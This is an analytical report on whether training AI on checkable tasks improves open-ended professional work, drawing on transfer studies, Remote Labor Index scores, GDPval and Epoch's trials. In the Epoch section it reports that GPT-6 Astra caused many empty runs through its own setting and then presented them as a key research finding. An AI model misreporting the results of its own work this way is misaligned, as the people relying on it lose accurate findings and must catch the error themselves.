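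How much a subject benefits from training on other subjects may depend on how much text about it the model has seen. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared reinforcement learning in six fields and reports that mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved readily after training in other fields. This weakens the case that transfer can make up for scarce data, because the fields with the least text may also benefit least from training elsewhere.

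### From mathematics to conversation

The studies so far used tests with answer keys. *Where and What to Reward?* comes closer to open-ended work because it includes the chat test AlpacaEval 2. The experiment kept the RL method fixed and changed the prompts, the reward or both. Each model was trained on 5,000 prompts or examples, except General-Reasoner, a published model trained on 46 times as many.

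| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Imitation of mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 5.2 |
| Imitation of conversations | 46.2 | 2.6 |
| RL on mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| RL on questions from many subjects, answers checked | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| General-Reasoner, answers checked | 77.0 | 30.3 |
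| RL on mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| RL on questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| RL on chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics alone improved chat performance 45 per cent as much as training on chat did, but using 46 times as many checkable questions did not raise the score further. Changing the reward helped a little on mathematics problems and much more on questions from many subjects, probably because answers to those questions can differ in more than the final result.

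In the other direction, training on chat requests, which have no answer key, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The gain came mainly from fewer reasoning errors, since few of the original mistakes were formatting errors. This suggests that either kind of training can bring out a general habit, but that conversation also involves something specific that training on checked answers doesn't teach.

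A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the two kinds of training in the same order, with 8.9 for mathematics and 21.9 for chat. The gap also appeared in a model twice the size. But these are small models answering a single message without extended reasoning, so training on checkable tasks may stop helping at a different level in a leading system.

These results give some support to Toner's guess about small hand-picked sets. With only 1,000 chat requests, the model scored 34.8, about as high as with any number of checkable questions, and the score was still rising at 5,000 requests. But the reward model had already learned from a large collection of people's choices between responses, and somebody would first have to collect similar choices for fundraising plans.

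Maths-trained models look worse when compared with models already trained to be helpful. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that open models with mathematics-focused RL did worse than ordinary chat models on a test of users' requests. Their skills did not extend to emails, essay outlines or to-do lists. Reasoning before answering did help when a reward model scored the answers during training, so the weakness came from what the models had practised, not from reasoning itself.

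### Judging by taste

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had more difficulty improving judgements of taste. They used four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix, such as deciding whether a user's request is sensitive, and compared models' answers with human verdicts. Their measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy on the "yes" cases with accuracy on the "no" cases.

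On most of the tasks, leading models did slightly worse when they reasoned first. On sensitive requests, for example, one model's score fell from 0.901 to 0.887. The team then used RL to train models on the tasks themselves. Mistral-7B, which is weaker at mathematics, improved on all four tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, which is strong at mathematics, got worse on three, and its score on sensitive requests fell from 0.805 to 0.749. After about 70 steps, it had largely stopped reasoning and was guessing the label.

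Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to a rigid mathematical style of thought. They may be right, but the two models differ in many other ways. When the team gave a bonus for longer reasoning, but only on correct answers, Qwen's score on sensitive requests rose to 0.851. So mathematical training did not permanently limit the model, though the improvement required an adapted reward and human verdicts from the new task.

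Skills can also transfer between kinds of open-ended work. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on medical tasks. The model's score rose by 10.3 points on hard health questions, 6.6 points on tasks in finance and law, and 8.0 points on a set that includes chemistry and consulting. A comparison model, trained from the same description but without the repairs to its rewards, gained only 1.2 and 4.7 points on the two non-medical sets.

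This is the most encouraging result for a field like fundraising, because training on one profession's tasks improved results in other professions more than half as much as in that profession. But those tests are scored with rubrics, so some of the gain may again come from answers that include more without giving better advice. Blind comparisons by lawyers would show how much of the gain comes from better advice.

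### Tools, files and narrow practice

Evidence is mixed on whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on programming and web search did not improve a model on three other tests of software tool use, but RL on a varied set of artificial tasks did. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL on more than 100,000 programming tasks also improved other tool use, mathematics and general reasoning. Both developers were describing their own models, and they used different tests. Both results suggest that variety matters, as the MiMo team trained across debugging, terminal commands, web development and general tools.

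Training on one task can fail to improve performance on others, even within the same profession. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to diagnose patients, then tested them on general medical questions. Reinforcement learning barely changed the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, which went from 53.5 to 52.5 per cent in English and from 82.8 to 82.9 per cent in Chinese. Imitation training changed a larger model's scores more, raising the English score by 5.5 points and lowering the Chinese score by 2.6. The training covered only one task and a limited number of cases, so these results are weak evidence of what broad medical training would do.

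A model can also learn a good method for one kind of problem and abandon it on another, so a high score on the training problems doesn't guarantee that the model will use the same method elsewhere. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used artificial tasks that reveal which strategy a model is following. Some models solved the training problems in the intended way but switched to a brittle strategy when the problems became harder or less familiar.

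### Skills that get worse

Training a model in one field can worsen its performance in another. *ACLArena* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, then search, then online shopping, followed by a final stage. Its mathematics score was 25.8 after the mathematics stage, 6.0 after the shopping stage and 10.2 at the end. Its score on a search test fell from 45.2 to 14.6 as soon as shopping training began and recovered only to 33.5. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) similarly found that training a model that handles images on reasoning rewards alone lowered its performance on perception by 7 per cent.

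If this always happened, a developer couldn't train a model for hundreds of professions one after another. But *Where and What to Reward?* found a fairly easy remedy. A model trained on an equal mix of mathematics and chat requests, all scored by the same reward model, kept its mathematics gains and scored 54.0 on the chat test. Training on mathematics first and chat afterwards also preserved the model's mathematical ability. The drawback is that developers have to keep training the model on old skills while they add new ones, and they need a usable reward for each.

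### Anthropic's claim and Ord's objection

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which Axios covered on 4 June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), argues against the possibility that AI progress might stall. It claims that "Every capability we can measure", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve." If true, this would make much of the concern about scarce and noisy training data less important.

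Toby Ord called this unsupported. He expects progress on tasks without a check to level off lower. The essay itself allows that more computing and data might not produce a great researcher's judgement, although it describes a stall as unlikely.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is its record of programming sessions. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The mix of problems also changed over time.

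Anthropic uses "open-ended" for problems without a clear specification, which is not the sense in which a fundraising plan is open-ended. In its example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a repair. An engineer would have had trouble saying in advance how to find the fault, but anybody could tell when the crashes had stopped. Improvement on such problems is impressive, but AI could still plateau at a lower level on work that has no such check.

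The evidence on judgement bears more directly on whether training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent.

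Over roughly the year to April 2026, Claude went from making a small training program 3 times faster to making it 52 times faster. The score for choosing next steps rose from 51 to 64 per cent. Both abilities improved, but these figures can't show whether they improved at the same pace, because the two measures have different units and different limits.

Even a shared rise would leave the eventual levels open. Suppose success follows an S-shaped curve

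p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the level at which it flattens, r is the speed of the rise and t₀ is its midpoint. A curve with K = 100 per cent can go from 26 to 76 per cent in six months, and so can a faster one with K = 80 per cent. Six months later the first would reach 97 per cent and the second 80. The start and end of Anthropic's series fit both.

More benchmarks with answer keys wouldn't settle whether training on checkable tasks improves other work. Developers can train models on tasks that a program can check, so these benchmarks measure progress on checkable tasks, which nobody disputes. A multiple-choice bar exam covers law, but a program can mark it, and a model could do well on it while remaining poor at advising a client. Anthropic's phrase "every capability we can measure" has the same weakness, because the capabilities in doubt are the ones that are hard to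 measure.

When a test relies on judges, their random errors can make a model seem to level off below its real ability. A judge that is too generous to newer work, like the one for the Remote Labor Index, can instead hide a real plateau.

The controlled evidence partly supports Ord. In *Where and What to Reward?*, chat performance levelled off lower with training on checkable tasks, even with far more questions. But adding a reward model raised that plateau, so it is specific to one training method and may not limit AI that also learns from people's judgements. To find out whether the combined method has a lower plateau of its own, people would have to grade successive models blind on the same open-ended tasks, by a fixed standard.

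## How well AI now does open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index comes close to such a test. Since October 2025, people have judged successive AI systems on the same 240 freelance projects, using a professional's finished work as the standard. At first, the best system met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent, according to the Dutch news report *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

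### How the index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork to supply projects for *Remote Labor Index*, paid them $41 on average for a sample of past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job and the product the professional delivered. One project is a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

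A grader compares the AI's work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client who commissioned the project would accept the AI's version. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall below professional standards. The comparison isn't blind, because graders use the professional's version as their reference.

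Scale Labs runs the grading, and its leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reports 94.4 per cent agreement between graders, with three people voting on each project. Almost all the work failed when the index launched, so chance alone would have produced about 95 per cent agreement. Agreement matters much more now that the best system passes two projects in five.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

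| Date | Best system | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Decoder and others first reported the July figure as 16.1 per cent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, so 16.1 per cent meant 35 successes. The later figure of 15.8 per cent corresponds to 38 successes in 240 projects, which suggests that Fable 5 succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

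Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale, says the top score doubles every three months. That fits the record so far, but two more doublings would take the score past 100 per cent. The odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. They rose about sevenfold between the launch and July, and nearly fourfold in the next four months. The scores therefore show no sign of levelling off, though there could still be a ceiling above about 40 per cent on projects like these.

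The latest jump also comes from a single model. The next four systems on the November list scored between 17.1 and 21.3 per cent, and one of them was Fable 5.1, the top model's immediate predecessor. Over 240 projects, the gap is too large to be chance, but only one developer has produced such a result so far.

How much further the score can rise depends on which failures remain. At launch, Scale Labs attributed 45.6 per cent of failures to poor quality, such as childlike drawings, 35.7 per cent to incomplete work, 17.6 per cent to faulty files and 14.8 per cent to inconsistencies. Some projects failed in more than one way. Judging quality usually takes a person, but a program can detect a corrupt file or a video that stops halfway, so developers can train models to avoid such faults much as they train them to pass software tests.

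If a system had repaired every failure at launch except those of poor quality, it would have passed roughly 55 per cent of the projects. A score of 41 per cent is therefore possible in principle without any progress on quality. The Center for AI Safety does report some progress on quality. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, although its rounded prongs still looked unprofessional. If poor checks are holding AI back, the score should rise more slowly once most of the remaining failures concern quality. This slowdown would at first look like a delay, and only a long standstill would suggest that the score had reached a ceiling.

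### Successes in the wrong places

According to Scale Labs, at launch AI did best at logos, advertisements, report writing, finding data and audio work such as sound effects. Welingelichte Kringen repeats that list and adds that programming projects often fail. If AI's performance depended only on whether work can be checked automatically, AI should do best at programming, since a logo has no correct answer to check against.

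However, this evidence is thin. The best system passed only six projects at launch, so the list describes a few successes by older agents. The Center for AI Safety counts coding among the work that current models can finish in minutes. The index also leaves out back-end development, which is work on the parts of a program that users never see, because graders can't easily inspect it in a web browser. The remaining games and web applications have to look right to a client as well as run.

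The web is full of finished pictures and recordings, and the agents at launch could use specialised generators for images, speech and video. For logos and sound effects, these plentiful examples may have made up for the lack of an automatic check. AI's success with them is therefore evidence against a limit on all work that is hard to check, but it is weak evidence about work with few public examples, such as fundraising plans.

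The Center for AI Safety also grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken a professional, and success rates were level or slightly higher for the longer ones. Because it is hard to assign credit across a long attempt, one would expect them to be lower.

The hours a person spends on a project are a poor guide to how many difficult decisions it involves. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, suggest that the long multimedia projects mostly contain a lot of fiddly detail. One freelancer took 60 hours to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. Software can do some of this detail quickly, but current models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does fast. The result is evidence against the idea that AI is limited by how long the work takes a person. It doesn't show how well AI does on projects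 whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded them.

OpenAI's figures for its own research also fit the argument poorly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that between August and October 2026, agents working without human help finished an estimated 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 43 per cent of tasks in building research infrastructure. The share was only 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models, although such software seems much easier to check than a memo.

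One possible explanation is that failures are easier to notice when work is easy to check. An engineer has to step in when a server crashes, but a mediocre summary can go out without anyone correcting it. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial correction. Counting tasks that needed no help may therefore overstate how well AI does the ones that are hard to check, so these figures are poor evidence for or against any of the three kinds of limit.

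### Comparing 97.6 per cent with 20.8 per cent

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a model that does far better at hard mathematics than at open-ended work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that it scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, whose problems very few freelance designers could solve. It scored 20.8 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which means clients would turn down about four-fifths of its attempts at freelancers' jobs.

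The 77-point difference does not measure how far open-ended work lags behind mathematics, because full marks mean different things on the two tests. FrontierMath requires a correct final answer to every problem, while the index requires matching the particular professional who did each job, which another competent freelancer might well fail to do. METR's maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of human-written code changes that their own projects had already adopted. If a second freelancer also passed 68 per cent of the time, Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent would be about 61 per cent of the human rate.

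A freelance project also has to satisfy many requirements at once. As a rough model, take a project with 20 requirements, each of which the AI meets independently with probability q. The chance that it meets them all is

q²⁰.

A model with q at 92.5 per cent passes 21 per cent of projects, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and one with q at 95.7 per cent passes 41 per cent, like Fable 5.2. A model can therefore get more than nine in ten details right and still fail most projects, and a small increase in q can roughly double its pass rate.

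Some of the difficulty is in operating the software. Agents have to use programs for 3D modelling, video and sound. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Developers can build simulated desktops for agents to practise on, so this difficulty is mainly a matter of cost.

Even with these allowances, the comparison fits the view that AI masters checkable work first. It can't show whether AI will master the rest later or never. A rival model had doubled GPT-6 Astra's score on the index about two months after Astra's launch, which makes a delay seem more likely.

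*AI #196*, a November newsletter by the blogger thezvi, shows a sharper contrast. It reports that Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It also calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing, but that is one reader's opinion, and graders of professional documents have judged them less harshly.

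### When experts compare finished documents

In GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, human experts compare a model's work with a professional's. By February 2026, the top score was 74 per cent, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Brand and Burnham, the experts preferred the model's work in 60 per cent of cases and called 14 per cent a tie. Leaving out the ties, the model won 70 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. GPT-4o had won only 12.5 per cent.

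Learning from human examples has therefore not held models below the level of these professionals, at least in the judgment of other professionals. This is good evidence against such a limit on well-specified office work that a reader can judge from the finished document. It is weaker evidence that the documents would achieve their purpose, because the graders didn't see them in use.

OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor while writing 22 per cent fewer tokens. The report gives no absolute score and doesn't state whether people or a model graded the work. The gain suggests continued improvement but doesn't show how close the work is to a professional's. A third version, run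 by the company Artificial Analysis, uses a model judge to compare models with each other and includes no human work, so its scores can't be compared with the 74 per cent.

### Work that somebody has to use

Epoch AI has been stricter when judging work it needed itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the organisation's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

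The models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement, as the argument predicts. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. This happened without any software fault, and it took someone who understood the experiment to recognise the mistake.

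*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for employees. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, so the limit on AI was temporary for that task. A test that drops its solved tasks will always consist of unsolved ones, even while AI takes over the job piece by piece, so the six models' results don't by themselves show a lasting limit.

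Researchers reached a similar verdict on two AI-written papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished work to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both papers. They may have undervalued approaches that differed from their own, and two papers are too few to establish a limit. Still, the result fits Epoch's experience that models are more reliable at running experiments than at interpreting them.

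### Money as the measure

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used a measure that didn't depend on a judge's taste. The AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Persuading someone to donate has no answer key and many acceptable approaches, so this is strong evidence against a general ceiling at expert level. Success is also easy to observe, so this case fits verifier's law. The night shelter could try such a system on its own donors and count the gifts, but it would have to wait much longer to see the effect on later gifts.

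A whole business takes even longer to judge. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments plan to build. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. A reader can be impressed by this work within an hour, but finding out whether the business will earn $20,000 means waiting to see whether customers buy.

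### Better models or better working conditions

Some of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores comes from giving the agents better conditions. In the first round they had one hour and at most $30 per project, and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a critic that sent faulty work back for revision. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more per token.

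Better test conditions probably don't explain most of the rise in scores. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 already had a much longer time limit and more software when it scored only about 4 per cent. In July, Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 under the same general set-up. Fable 5's larger budget may have helped, but much of the extra money went towards its higher prices.

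The same caution applies to the November score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces better vision, which should help with visual projects, and a lower price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a fixed dollar budget buys more work than it did with Fable 5.1. If the tools or the budget also changed, those changes would account for part of the jump.

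In OpenAI's internal results, agents finished 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. But the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 by October, so some of the recent improvement may come from buying more attempts.

Failed attempts also cost money. A client who tries AI first and hires a professional if it fails saves money on average only if

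c + v < s·h,

where c is the cost of the AI's attempt, v the cost of checking it, s the chance of success and h the professional's fee. For a project at the median fee of $200, a success rate of 15.8 per cent justifies spending up to $32 on the attempt and the check together. At 41.3 per cent the limit is $83. Fable 5's budget of up to $150 could easily exceed either amount, although it would be reasonable for a more expensive project. The index's own measure of savings leaves out money spent on failed attempts, so it gives a rosier picture than a client would see.

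By developers' own accounts, the cost of using AI for open-ended work is falling quickly. OpenAI claims, according to IBTimes UK, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5 per cent of the estimated cost per task. The comparison is imperfect, because the scores gave credit for partly completed work and the leaderboard had excluded nine of Fable's 122 tasks. But the estimated cost difference is twentyfold, so Astra would still be cheaper even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

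### Tasks that arrive ready to do

Lower prices don't help with the parts of a job that the tests leave out. Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index and GDPval give the model all the information it needs and little else, and that the model can't ask the client a question or revise its work after feedback. They expect that if models score highly, people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, but still do much of the job themselves.

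APEX-Agents, a test from Mercor, has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files mixed in among duplicates and unfinished projects. Its tasks take experts about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, yet the best model scored only 30 per cent in February 2026. Untidy files may explain part of the difference from GDPval's 74 per cent. Mercor had also refined the tasks to make them harder for models, and a model marked the results against a rubric, and either could have contributed too.

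If the night shelter's plan were a project in the index, the AI would receive a donor list, the accounts, a set of suitable foundations and a brief explaining what the trustees wanted. The fundraiser who wrote the original plan would have supplied all of this, having already learned which information mattered. Graders would then compare the AI's plan with hers. They wouldn't see the director's conversations with donors, because the index excludes projects that require human interaction, and they wouldn't wait a year to see how much money the plan raised. A high score would show that AI can write a professional plan once somebody has found out what should go into it.
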